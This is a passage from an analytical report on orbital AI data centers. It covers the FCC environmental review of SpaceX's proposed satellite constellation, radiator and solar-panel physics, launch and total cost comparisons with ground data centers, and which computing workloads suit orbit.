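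The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County* makes the groups' case harder. The Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of a review and said that agencies needn't study the effects of separate projects. The FCC could therefore argue that soot from launches is the Federal Aviation Administration's concern. Metal from re-entry is harder to separate from the license. The Court said that a project's effects can include pollution that travels downwind, and Morgan Lewis suggests that challengers could compare falling satellites to such pollution.

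The FCC sided with SpaceX's reading as early as August 2025, when it proposed to treat space operations as outside NEPA. A fact sheet for the final version, FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), emphasizes savings of more than $2 billion in permitting costs for communications infrastructure over ten years. Yet in an April 2026 order for another satellite company, the FCC had counted efforts to reduce light pollution as in the public interest, which fits poorly with its later view that astronomy is outside its jurisdiction.

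SpaceX's claim that other agencies already review launches may also weaken. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for some launches and re-entries, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

The groups have the better reading of "entirely", since SpaceX itself offers to study how its satellites affect the atmosphere. It is much less certain that a court would overrule the FCC. Even if the groups won, the FCC could carry out the review and then approve the same million satellites.

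### Who bears the costs and who gets a say

| | Ground data center | Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Local officials, and voters where there is a referendum | The FCC |
| How the public takes part | Hearings, petitions and sometimes a binding vote | Written comments |
| Where the costs fall | Mainly one town or county, and its electricity grid | Everywhere under the satellites' orbits |
| Typical complaints | Bills, water, noise and land | Night sky, research and the upper atmosphere |
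| How opponents can stop it | Win a local vote | Persuade the FCC, Congress or a court |

Anyone in the world could comment on Starmind, and the International Astronomical Union, Britain's Royal Astronomical Society and the European Southern Observatory all did. But the first deadline was March 6, five weeks after SpaceX applied and almost three months before it supplied the satellites' size and weight. The FCC has to examine formal objections, but it doesn't have to follow the majority, whereas a few hundred voters could decide the outcome in a small town in November.

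The American Astronomical Society also complained that no other licensing agency can consider the effects on optical and infrared astronomy. By contrast, a town council voting on a data center can consider noise, water and the view together.

The harms of Starmind would be spread across many more people than those of a ground data center. A slightly thinner ozone layer might cause more total harm than a noisy building, but each person's share would be too small to motivate them to collect signatures, so effective opposition is less likely.

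Some people would lose more than others. Astronomers could lose data, and Pacific Islanders who navigate by the stars could lose part of a traditional skill. The petition cites a forecast that visitors who come for dark skies will spend $5.8 billion on the Colorado Plateau in the American West during the 2020s. Towns there could lose business because of a project they had no chance to vote on. People living near launch sites would hear an average of 16 launches a day if SpaceX flew 6,000 a year.

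Computing in orbit avoids local vetoes but draws different opponents. Voters in Conneaut, Ohio, can keep a 26-megawatt data center out of their town but can't stop 130 satellites with the same total power from passing overhead. They influence the FCC through Congress, which writes the laws that govern it, and through the president, who nominates its commissioners.

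## Cooling and launching a gigawatt of computing

A 1-gigawatt data center in orbit would draw as much power as a large campus on the ground. It would need about 8,300 racks, each holding 72 GPUs and drawing 120 kilowatts, most likely with one rack per satellite. Together, the satellites would have to shed a gigawatt of heat, generate a gigawatt of electricity and reach orbit at a price customers would pay.

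### How much heat a panel can radiate

On the ground, air or water carries away a computer's heat. In a vacuum, a satellite has to emit it as infrared light from a radiator. The power it can emit is:

P = εσAT⁴

A is the emitting area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature.

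At 20°C, a perfectly emitting surface radiates 419 watts per square meter, so a flat panel with both faces open to space radiates 837 watts per square meter of panel. Output rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so warming the panel to 60°C increases it by two-thirds.

A radiator also absorbs sunlight and heat from Earth, which it has to emit too. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed cost study from a research group, assumes white paint with an emissivity of 0.92 that absorbs 9% of sunlight. It finds that a radiator at 20°C has a net output of 633 watts per square meter. The World Economic Forum (2026) attributes the same figure to a Starcloud white paper.

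That figure is slightly too high for a panel facing the Sun. Forethought applies the 9% to Earth's infrared too, but a surface absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, so the share should be 92%. Forethought also counts Earth's heat on only one face. The table corrects both errors.

| Watts per square meter of panel | At 20°C | At 60°C |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect emitter, two faces | 837 | 1,397 |
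| White paint, two faces | 770 | 1,285 |
| Heat absorbed from Earth, including reflected sunlight | −125 | −125 |
| Net output, edge-on to the Sun | 645 | 1,160 |
| Direct sunlight on one face | −123 | −123 |
| Net output, facing the Sun | 522 | 1,037 |

An operator can recover the loss by turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun, so the correction doesn't undermine Forethought's view that cooling is manageable.

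It is harder to say how hot the radiator can run. According to Forethought, GPUs slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, and liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. That limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60°C. Musk has claimed that GPUs are designed to operate at 97°C, and van Berkel uses that temperature to estimate the radiators on a Starlink satellite. But a radiator can be hotter than the chips it cools only if a heat pump raises the temperature, and the pump also needs power. Forethought thinks heat pumps would not be worth the trouble.

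### Why published radiator areas differ

Saxena's article gives 13,000 square feet of radiator per megawatt, or about 830 watts per square meter. The figure comes from *The "Physics Wall"* (SatNews, 2026), which assumes a temperature of 20°C. It matches what a perfect emitter would radiate from two faces at that temperature if it absorbed no heat from the Sun or Earth.

The consultancy BCG allows 400 square meters for 100 kilowatts, or 250 watts per square meter, but doesn't give a temperature. Its figure fits a radiator with one painted face at about 23°C, absorbing 150 watts per square meter from its surroundings, much better than one with two painted faces that absorbs nothing. The second radiator would be at −52°C, which makes no sense for cooling computers. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability*, also assumes 150 watts of absorbed heat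 per square meter. SatNews and BCG therefore probably assume nearly the same temperature. The second face accounts for a factor of two in the difference between their figures, and paint and absorbed heat account for the rest.

A different SatNews article, *The Fractal Lab* (2026), gives 700 to 850 watts per square meter for a single face at 77°C. This is not the same estimate, although it looks like it.

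| Radiator | Watts per square meter | One 120-kilowatt rack | 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted, two faces, edge-on to the Sun, 60°C | 1,160 | 103 m² | 0.9 km² |
| SatNews: perfect emitter, two faces, 20°C | 830 | 145 m² | 1.2 km² |
| Painted, two faces, edge-on to the Sun, 20°C | 645 | 186 m² | 1.6 km² |
| Turyshev: 77°C, with 25% extra power for the satellite itself | 400 | 300 m² | 2.5 km² |
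| BCG | 250 | 480 m² | 4 km² |
| International Space Station | 166 | 723 m² | 6 km² |

The last row is the skeptics' best number because it comes from working hardware. SpaceWar reports that the station sheds 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator, which astronauts took 13 years to assemble. But the station's ammonia coolant leaves the radiators at about −40°C, according to Forethought. Computers can run much warmer than that, and warmer radiators shed more heat per square meter, so 1 to 2 square kilometers is a more reasonable estimate for the gigawatt.

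SpaceX's plans fit the warmer end of that range. BCG says the company has unveiled radiators of 110 square meters. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects 120 gigawatts from a million satellites, or 120 kilowatts each. At that power, if the radiators have two painted faces and stay edge-on to the Sun, they would run at about 55°C, which today's chips could tolerate. The upper estimate of 200 kilowatts from the section on Starmind would require about 96°C, so 120 kilowatts is more believable.

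Newer chips make this harder. At a conference in May, Paul Struhsaker, a former vice president at the chip maker AMD, said that each card in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation draws 2.3 kilowatts (David, 2026, *The orbital data center thesis just became an economics question*). In a rack of 72, the cards alone would draw about 166 kilowatts, so a 120-kilowatt satellite could run the rack only below full speed.

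Some skeptical figures are hard to use because they lack context. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites 2.15 million square feet (0.2 square kilometers) of radiator for a single orbital data center but gives no power rating. A gigawatt would need far more. Oguz Karasu of the University of Oxford, speaking at the same conference as Struhsaker, said that cooling 50 megawatts would take a structure as large as the space station. With radiators at 20°C, it would take more than 180 times the station's radiator area.

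The radiators for a gigawatt of computing would be spread over thousands of satellites, each with a panel about half the size of a tennis court.

Debris is also less likely to puncture a smaller radiator. If debris punctures each square meter φ times a year on average, the chance that a radiator of area A survives t years without a puncture is e^(−φAt). If a 100-square-meter radiator has a 90% chance of surviving five years, a 400-square-meter one has a 66% chance. Turyshev therefore expects large radiators to need separate cooling loops, so that one hole doesn't drain the whole system. The extra valves and pipes add weight.

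Weight is the main limit on cooling. The space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 77,000 tons of them. Forethought expects thin carbon-fiber panels to shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the total to between 2,800 and 5,700 tons. Turyshev estimates 12,500 tons. Nobody has flown the lighter panels at this scale, but NASA's ground tests of carbon radiators suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, which would mean about 11,000 tons, close to Turyshev's figure.

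### Solar panels

Solar panels need even more area than radiators. In full sunlight, panels with an efficiency of 20% would need 3.7 square kilometers to generate a gigawatt, slightly more than the area of New York's Central Park (about 3.4). Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year, which leaves 66% after five years. To still generate a gigawatt then, and to allow for 5% lost sunlight, the operator would have to start with about 5.9 square kilometers. Turyshev's more detailed calculation gives 5.6.

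This wear may also explain why SpaceX plans for 120 kilowatts per satellite. Each satellite's 700 square meters of panels could generate about 190 kilowatts when new and about 125 after five years.

The estimates assume an orbit along the line between day and night. By Turyshev's formulas, a satellite in an ordinary orbit at 550 kilometers, which passes through Earth's shadow, would need about 66% more panel area to run continuously at full power. It would also need 5 to 12 kilograms of batteries per kilowatt, depending on how deeply it drains them. Draining them deeply is risky because they would have to last roughly 30,000 cycles in five years.

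How much more energy a solar panel produces in orbit depends on the ground site it is compared with. Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, says panels produce about eight times as much in orbit. Forethought estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on the ground. Eight times is plausible for a cloudy site, but a company that wanted cheap solar power wouldn't build there.

Using the backs of the solar panels as radiators would save weight. The World Economic Forum rejects this idea because solar panels have to face the Sun and heat would have to travel a long way from the GPUs. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips over thousands of panels, which avoids the second problem because the heat has only a short distance to travel.

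Cooling is a smaller problem than it sounds. A dark panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and emits well from both faces settles at roughly 60°C, which is cool enough for GPUs. Running computers on the panel's electricity doesn't make it hotter overall, because that energy came from the same sunlight. The likely drawback is that chips spread over a long row of panels can't exchange data as easily as chips in one rack.

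### What a gigawatt weighs and what launching it costs

BCG estimates that launching a gigawatt of computing would cost about $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies a weight of 20,000 tons, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. The table applies three launch prices to that weight and to four others. In April, Johnston put the current price at $2,800 per kilogram, according to Via Satellite, and BCG expects the price to fall to perhaps $100.

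| Source of the weight | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch at $2,800 | Launch at $1,500 | Launch at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's projection | 10 | $28 billion | $15 billion | $1 billion |
| BCG | 20 | $56 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| SpaceX's 3-ton satellite at 120 kilowatts | 25 | $70 billion | $38 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Turyshev (representative value; the full range is 34 to 59) | 40 | $112 billion | $60 billion | $4 billion |
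| NSDPI, based on current Starlink satellites | 48 | $134 billion | $72 billion | $4.8 billion |

BCG's weight figure is somewhat optimistic. Van Berkel lists SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite at 2 tons and 100 kilowatts, which also comes to 20 kilograms per kilowatt. But that power figure assumes solar cells with 30% efficiency. Forethought estimates about 50 kilowatts for nearly the same panel area, which doubles the weight to 40 kilograms per kilowatt. A satellite designed for computing could be lighter, and SpaceX's figures suggest that it will be, but 10 kilograms per kilowatt would be a quarter of V3's weight per kilowatt by Forethought's estimate.

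Current prices are also uncertain. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 is $74 million for up to 22 tons, or about $3,360 per kilogram with a full load. At that price, BCG's gigawatt would cost $67 billion to launch. Forethought and BCG both put today's cost at about $1,500 per kilogram.

A much lower price depends on Starship. Forethought assumes that each Starship costs $90 million to build and estimates the cost per kilogram from how often SpaceX can reuse it:

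| How SpaceX uses Starship | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Discards both stages after one flight | $475 |
| Flies the booster 10 times and discards the upper stage | $228 |
| Flies both stages 10 times | $93 |
| Flies both stages 25 times | $51 |
| Flies both stages 100 times | $19 |

SpaceX would pay these costs for its own satellites, but it could charge other companies much more. A startup like Starcloud therefore can't count on paying $93 per kilogram even if Starship achieves that cost. BCG and NSDPI both expect companies that build both the satellites and the rockets to have the greatest advantage.

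### Launch supply in late 2026

Launches became scarcer in the weeks around the New Orleans panel. A Vulcan rocket failed on November 15 and destroyed 40 of Amazon's internet satellites, and Saxena reported that Vulcan could stay grounded for months. SpaceX had also paused Falcon 9 launches from Florida for at least six weeks after October 20 to make room for Starship. The pause may help orbital computing in the long run, since only Starship could make it cheap, but until Starship works, companies have fewer launches of the rocket they use now.

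Falcon 9 couldn't realistically launch a gigawatt of computing. Carrying BCG's figure of 20,000 tons would take more than 900 launches. SpaceX flew 12 to 16 Falcon 9s a month in 2025, so at that rate it would need about five years even if it launched nothing else, and by then the first satellites would be due for replacement. Starship could carry the same load in about 133 launches of 150 tons each.

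By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times. SpaceX had caught its booster with the launch tower's mechanical arms on several flights and had flown one booster twice, but it had not yet caught or reused an upper stage. The upper stage failed on three flights in a row in early 2025, then survived re-entry and splashed down under control on the next two. Musk called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem".

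That record supports Forethought's $228 figure much better than its $93 figure, because the lower one requires the upper stage to fly ten times. Musk said in late 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Johnston expects frequent Starship flights in three to five years, and Forethought considers that timeline plausible if development stays on track.

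Other rockets are further behind. Blue Origin landed a New Glenn booster in November 2025, but the rocket carries only 45 tons, and the company has shelved work on reusing its upper stage. China doesn't expect its Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tons, to fly before 2030.

Launch permits are another limit. Forethought reports that federal site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year. At 150 tons per launch, those flights could carry about one gigawatt of computing a year by BCG's weight estimate, or half a gigawatt by Turyshev's. According to a more recent SatNews headline, SpaceX has asked to fly up to 456 times a year from its Starbase site alone.

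### The total cost

Van Berkel estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, including $12 billion to $20 billion for chips and other computing hardware, and about $900 million a year to run. Forethought calculates the cost over five years, including power and operations, and counts only a quarter of the building's cost because it assumes the building lasts 20 years. Its total is $37.6 billion with grid power, $36.8 billion with the center's own solar panels and gas turbines, and $42.5 billion with solar panels and batteries alone.

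The next table gives a similar estimate for orbit, in billions of dollars. It uses Forethought's $25.6 billion for computing hardware and BCG's figure for weight. The satellites cost $22 per watt in the first three rows, as NSDPI assumes for today's Starlink satellites, and less in the last two. Because nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, the table adds 38% to the cost of the satellites and launch, as Forethought does.

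| Case | Computing hardware | Satellites | Launch | Extra for failed chips | Total for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's satellites, launch at $2,800 | 25.6 | 22 | 56 | 29.6 | 133 |
| Today's satellites, launch at $1,500 | 25.6 | 22 | 30 | 19.8 | 97 |
| Today's satellites, launch at $100 | 25.6 | 22 | 2 | 9.1 | 59 |
| Satellites at $10 per watt, launch at $100 | 25.6 | 10 | 2 | 4.6 | 42 |
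| Satellites at $5 per watt, launch at $100 | 25.6 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 35 |
| Forethought's range for the ground | | | | | 37–43 |

Cheap launches are necessary but not enough. Even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the gigawatt would cost about $59 billion with today's satellites, well above the cost on the ground. To compete, the company would also have to build satellites for less than half of today's price per watt. That may be possible, since SpaceX already mass-produces satellites, but skeptics have good reason to question the cost of the satellites as well as the launches.

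Forethought estimates that about 9% of GPUs failed per year in a 16,384-GPU cluster that Meta ran on the ground. At that rate, an operator would lose 38% of its chips over five years. That figure is uncertain in both directions. If the operator cares only about the total work done in that time, 25% more hardware would be enough, but radiation could make chips fail faster in orbit than on the ground.

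Published estimates vary widely. Forethought's three orbital cases cost $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The $30.3 billion case is the optimists' strongest result because it costs less than every option on the ground, but it assumes that engineers can cut the weight of the servers by more than half.

NSDPI has the most pessimistic total. Its estimate uses a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, in which five years of operation, excluding the chips, cost $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Even with launch at $1 per kilogram, the orbital total would be $58.9 billion. But the model's satellites spend 40% of their time in shadow, and an orbit in constant sunlight would reduce the number needed by more than a third. NSDPI finds that orbit could be slightly cheaper than the ground if launch fell to $30 per kilogram,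 satellites cost $10 per watt, and several other improvements came at the same time.

BCG estimates that computing would cost $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. GPUs make up about half of the orbital total, so they alone would cost more than an entire ground data center, including its GPUs. BCG must therefore assume that orbit needs far more chips, or more expensive ones. Launch makes up only about a fifth of the orbital total, so orbit would still be roughly twice as expensive if launches were free.

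BCG expects the cost of computing in orbit to fall to about 1.5 times the cost on the ground within a decade if launch prices fall by two-thirds, satellites weigh half as much and 10% of them fail. If 30% fail, computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground. In BCG's most favorable case, with Starship fully reusable and a failure rate of 5%, it would still cost 1.1 times as much.

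Turyshev estimates that buildings, power and cooling on the ground cost $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites could match that cost only if building and launching them cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9's list price per kilogram, which covers only the launch, is 3.4 to 13.5 times as high.

A fair comparison also has to include the cost of new power plants on the ground, since scarce electricity is Ward's main argument for orbit. Forethought's most expensive ground option, solar panels with enough batteries for several days, costs about $20 billion per gigawatt. Plant Vogtle's new reactors cost $18.4 billion each. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching the gigawatt would alone cost more than either. At $100 per kilogram, launch becomes a minor cost and the comparison favors orbit. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit becomes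 cheaper than a ground system of solar panels and gas turbines when the launch price falls to about $250 per kilogram.

### Whether launch is a one-time bill

Ward argued in New Orleans that launch is a one-time cost and that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades.

Current satellites typically last only five to seven years, according to BCG, and NSDPI expects chips to need replacing every five to six. BCG's totals also imply repeated launches. A fifth of its 20-year cost is $132 billion to $150 billion per gigawatt, enough to launch the whole fleet four to five times at $30 billion each time.

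A company could build satellites that last longer, but they would be expensive. The toughest solar cells lose only about 0.2% of their output a year, while ordinary silicon cells that lost 8% a year would have only 19% of their output left after 20 years. The toughest cells cost $50 to $100 per watt, according to Forethought, compared with less than 50 cents for silicon. For a gigawatt, the cells alone would cost at least $50 billion.

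Old chips are a problem even if they still work. Forethought expects the work chips do per watt to grow by a factor of 5 to 10 every few years. Turyshev calculates that if a tenth of the satellites fail each year, useful computing costs 1.27 times as much over five years as it would with no failures. If ground computers also improve by 20% a year, the factor rises to 1.93.

Ward's argument is stronger for a satellite that has already reached orbit. A ground data center pays for the electricity its old chips use and could give that power to newer ones. An old satellite gets free power that nobody else can use, so it makes sense to keep it running until it fails. But it would earn less each year, and the operator would still need new satellites to keep up with competitors.

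The need to replace satellites also weakens Johnston's claim that orbit can match the ground on cost at a launch price of about $500 per kilogram. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says that infrastructure in orbit could cost under $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground. Starcloud's planned satellites weigh 15 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching them at that price would add $7.5 million per megawatt. The total of $12.5 million matches the ground, but the operator would have to spend it again every five years, or $50 million per megawatt over 20 years. A data center on the ground would cost $30 million to $33 million per megawatt over the same period, including van Berkel's figure for running costs. Both totals exclude the chips.

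Struhsaker proposes a satellite that lasts 20 to 25 years, with computer cards that a robot could swap every five. This would come close to Ward's one-time bill, because most of the weight would stay in orbit. If the computers made up a fifth of the weight, replacing them three times would add 60% to the original launch bill, compared with 300% for replacing the whole satellite. But BCG rates maintenance in orbit as the least mature technology the industry needs and expects it to take more than ten years. Struhsaker also thinks large orbital data centers need launch prices below $300 per kilogram.

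Launch cost hardly matters for the small computers that OrbitsEdge plans to sell. Launching a 2-kilogram Edge1 would cost about $5,600 at Johnston's price, so an operator could afford to put a new one on every satellite it builds.

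## How much ground computing could satellites replace?

The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit in January 2026, according to Saxena. If each carried a 10-watt computer like Edge1, the computers would use about 169 kilowatts in total, or 0.7% of the power of one 25-megawatt data center. That is a high estimate, because more than half of those satellites provide internet service and don't photograph the ground.

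The saving on the ground would be smaller still, because onboard processing mostly reduces the data sent down. Singh (2026), in *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?*, reduced satellite images of Seattle and Bengaluru to outlines of their clouds, which cut the data by at least 99.7%. Singh ran the test on the ground, using cloud labels that came with the images. A satellite that did the same would save a lot of radio time but would barely reduce the AI training and inference that drive data center construction.

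No published forecast of data-center demand gives a separate figure for satellite imagery, but a rough upper estimate is possible. A thousand satellites like the imaginary 1-meter one could photograph an area as large as the whole Earth every day. If a large model used a trillion operations on each of the day's 2 billion tiles, about 60 H100s running at a fifth of their rated speed could keep up, drawing less than 100 kilowatts.

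Storage would take more power than analysis. The satellites would produce about 1.6 million terabytes a year before compression. If a 20-terabyte drive draws 8 watts, storing three copies of ten years of images would take about 19 megawatts. That is about 0.04% of the capacity of American data centers, which was more than 47 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF in Utility Dive. Repeated analysis of old images would add to that, but satellite imagery is very probably less than 0.1% of American data centers' load today.

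### Signal delay, bandwidth and clouds

A signal takes 2.3 milliseconds to reach a satellite 700 kilometers overhead, and the answer takes as long to come back. The round trip of about 5 milliseconds is as long as one by fiber to a ground data center 470 kilometers away, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass than in a vacuum. The table gives travel time without processing or switching.

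| Route | Distance each way | Up and down, or there and back |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite directly overhead | 700 km | 5 milliseconds |
| Same satellite, 25 degrees above the horizon | 1,390 km | 9 milliseconds |
| Overhead, then 5,000 km by laser relay | 5,700 km | 38 milliseconds |
| Overhead, then 10,000 km by laser relay | 10,700 km | 71 milliseconds |
| Ground data center by fiber | 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds |
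| Ground data center by fiber | 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds |

Over very long distances, the route through space can be faster than fiber. But a satellite at 700 kilometers stays more than 25 degrees above the horizon for less than six minutes, so any longer task needs relays or a handover to another satellite.

For most work, capacity matters more than these delays. BCG puts today's radio downlinks at 1 to 10 gigabits per second. At the lower speed, a terabyte takes more than two hours, so a few milliseconds of travel time make no difference. Uplinks are often at most a tenth as fast, according to Singh. Sending a terabyte up at 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours.

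Laser links have exceeded 200 gigabits per second, which would move a terabyte in 40 seconds under a clear sky. If clouds block each of four ground stations half the time, and the weather at each is independent, all four are blocked for an average of an hour and a half a day. Eight stations would reduce that to about six minutes. When every station is blocked, an operator could switch to radio, but at a small fraction of the speed.

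### Which kinds of work suit orbit

| Work | Acceptable delay | Data to and from the ground | Repair | Security | Suits orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite data | Minutes to hours; less for warnings | Much less than sending raw images | A failure affects one satellite | Software updates need protection | Yes |
| AI inference | Under a second to hours | Little for text, a lot for video | Other satellites can take over | Models are hard to steal physically, but links can fail under jamming | Yes, if costs fall |
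| AI training | Days or weeks | Large data sets, plus huge traffic between satellites | Failures interrupt the whole job | Similar to inference | Small models only |
| Storage and backup | Minutes to days | A lot when restoring files | Needs copies on several satellites | The main attraction | Small, valuable archives |
| Ordinary cloud services | Often milliseconds | Large and constant | Needs frequent upgrades | Needs urgent patches | Rarely |

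Processing satellite data is the easiest work to move to orbit because the data starts there. Singh scores several kinds of work from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including tolerance of delay and where the data originates. Processing radio signals that satellites pick up gets the highest average, 4.4. Preparing satellite images gets 4.2, and running language models in batches gets 3.2.

**AI inference** is the most important case because it is large and fairly easy to divide. Forethought and the consultancy Bain expect inference to suit orbit before training does. A satellite generating 500,000 words a second would send only about 24 megabits per second, a small part of the 1 gigabit per second that each Starmind satellite might get. The same connection could carry only about 200 video streams at 5 megabits per second each.

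Long conversations are harder to handle because the model keeps a working memory of everything the user has sent, which can reach many gigabytes for a large set of documents. When the satellite moves out of range, reaching it through a relay is better than copying that memory to the next satellite. The relay adds a delay that would bother someone playing a fast video game, but hardly anyone waiting for an AI agent to finish an hour of programming.

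Forethought thinks orbit would protect AI models from thieves who need physical access or help from an employee on site, but notes that hackers could still attack the ground stations and that satellites are easier to destroy than data centers on the ground. Jamming is a more immediate problem. In 2026, Iran jammed Starlink and caused more than 80% of data packets to be lost, though SpaceX cut the losses to about 10% in some areas. A hospital that relied on a model in orbit would need a backup on the ground.

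Experts disagree about moving **AI training** to orbit. NSDPI expects it to move early because it runs in batches and no user is waiting for an immediate answer. Training can tolerate a slow link to the user, but the processors also have to wait for each other. In ERP Today's *AI’s Data Center Crunch Sends Compute Ambitions into Orbit*, Brandon Karpf of the telecommunications company NTT compares satellite lasers, which carry about 100 gigabits per second, with Nvidia's connection to a single GPU in a training cluster, which carries about 7.2 terabits per second.

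Karpf's comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the higher speed applies to GPUs in the same rack, and a satellite could carry a whole rack. Between racks, ground data centers commonly give each GPU about 400 gigabits per second. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore still has almost 29 terabits per second, or 288 times the capacity of one satellite laser.

Training also depends more on repair. Meta's 16,384-GPU cluster on the ground had a hardware failure about every three hours, according to Forethought, but technicians could replace the parts while training continued from a saved copy. Singh's score of 3.0 for training, only slightly below the score for inference, is too high because none of the five criteria measures the links between processors. NSDPI's argument is stronger for a model small enough to train on one satellite, especially if the data comes from space.

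Stephen Eisele, president of Lonestar, calls **storage and backup** the near-term "killer application", according to ERP Today. Storage needs far less power than AI and is easy to spread over many satellites, which makes it a sensible first product for Lonestar. But because it needs so much less power, moving it to orbit would free very little power on the ground.

The slow link limits how much a backup in orbit can usefully hold, because the owner may need everything back at once. At 10 gigabits per second, restoring a terabyte takes 13 minutes, but a thousand terabytes takes more than nine days. A government could reasonably keep its land registry or citizenship records in orbit, but not a copy of every file it owns.

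Karpf found only one convincing near-term business for computing in orbit, "sovereign" cloud services that keep data under one country's legal control. A satellite can do this without a building that an invader could seize. But a country can get much of the same protection by keeping servers in a friendly state, as Estonia does in Luxembourg, where technicians can reach them.

**Ordinary cloud services** are the least suited to orbit. Customers expect to rent more or fewer computers as their needs change, and Karpf notes that an operator can't easily expand hardware it has already launched. Websites and videos already come from servers close to their users. Business software makes many small requests in sequence. If a program on the ground consulted a database in orbit 50 times to build one page, the signals' travel alone would take about a quarter of a second, while the same exchanges within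 a single building might take a tenth of that.

Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, considers it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centers will be practical or economical in the next decade or two. His company sells computing on the ground, so it has an interest in that answer. But the obstacle he names, expensive and infrequent launches, is the same one Starcloud is counting on Starship to remove.

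### Demand on the ground and supply in orbit

BloombergNEF's main forecast, as Utility Dive reports it, puts US data centers at 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 194 gigawatts in 2035. Eight months earlier, the firm had expected about a third less for 2030. S&P Global expects more than 180 gigawatts in 2030. The two firms also start from different figures; S&P counts 64.4 gigawatts of grid power at the end of 2025, including cryptocurrency mining.

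Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts electricity use instead of capacity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, which is 11.8% of American electricity and an average of 74 gigawatts. Its estimates of the average range from 59 to 96 gigawatts. The average is lower than the capacity because data centers rarely run at full power. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 9% to 17% of the country's electricity.

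Even BloombergNEF's forecast implies about 14 gigawatts of new capacity a year. SpaceX would have to add about 325 Starmind satellites a day, at 120 kilowatts per satellite, to absorb that growth, and this would not replace any existing data centers.

The next table compares forecasts for orbit with BloombergNEF's total for the United States in 2030, except in the last row, which uses 2035. The shares overstate how much American computing could move to orbit, because the satellites would serve the whole world.

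| Case | Capacity in orbit | Date | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Pu, GF Securities | 5 GW | 2028 | 4% |
| Forethought, slow scenario | 4 GW | 2031 | 3% |
| Forethought, fast scenario | Up to 100 GW | End of 2030 | 85% |
| Minimum under Starmind's license, at 120 kilowatts per satellite | 12 GW | November 2035 | 6% |

Pu's forecast of 5 gigawatts is hard to accept as it stands. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) notes that 10,000 racks at Pu's own average power would come to only 2.8 gigawatts. Another calculation, based on an unconfirmed rack order, gives 1.05 gigawatts.

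Forethought's fast scenario relies on more than 10,000 Starship launches in a year, or about 27 a day. Giella reports that SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025. Forethought treats the scenario as an upper limit. It thinks orbit probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first. During the 2030s, it thinks much or even most new computing capacity could be built in orbit.

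The license dates are deadlines, so SpaceX may move much faster. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expects the first computing satellite to fly in 2027, and Musk has promised large-scale deployment by 2028. Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office told Giella that satellites able to replace large ground data centers will come in the mid-2030s. Howard has no commercial interest in the satellites, and the later date fits Starship's record better.

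The number of launches would limit how much computing could move to orbit, even if the computers worked perfectly there. According to Giella, a report from the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, estimates that keeping 10% of the AI capacity needed in 2030 in orbit would take at least 700 Starship-sized launches a year. That is almost five times the 145 that federal site approvals allow.

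A reasonable estimate is that orbit will provide about 1% of American data-center capacity or less in 2030. By 2035 it could provide around 5%, if Starship becomes cheap and SpaceX at least keeps to its license. BCG forecasts that orbit could take 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040. Until at least the mid-2030s, the number of satellites will limit orbital computing more than the amount of suitable work. Even if only a tenth of the load in 2030 suited orbit, handling it would take about 100,000 Starmind satellites.

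### Companies planning for orbit are still building on the ground

SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Sataua (2026). On the company's October 20 earnings call, Musk set a goal of adding about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027 and was "highly confident" of it, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).
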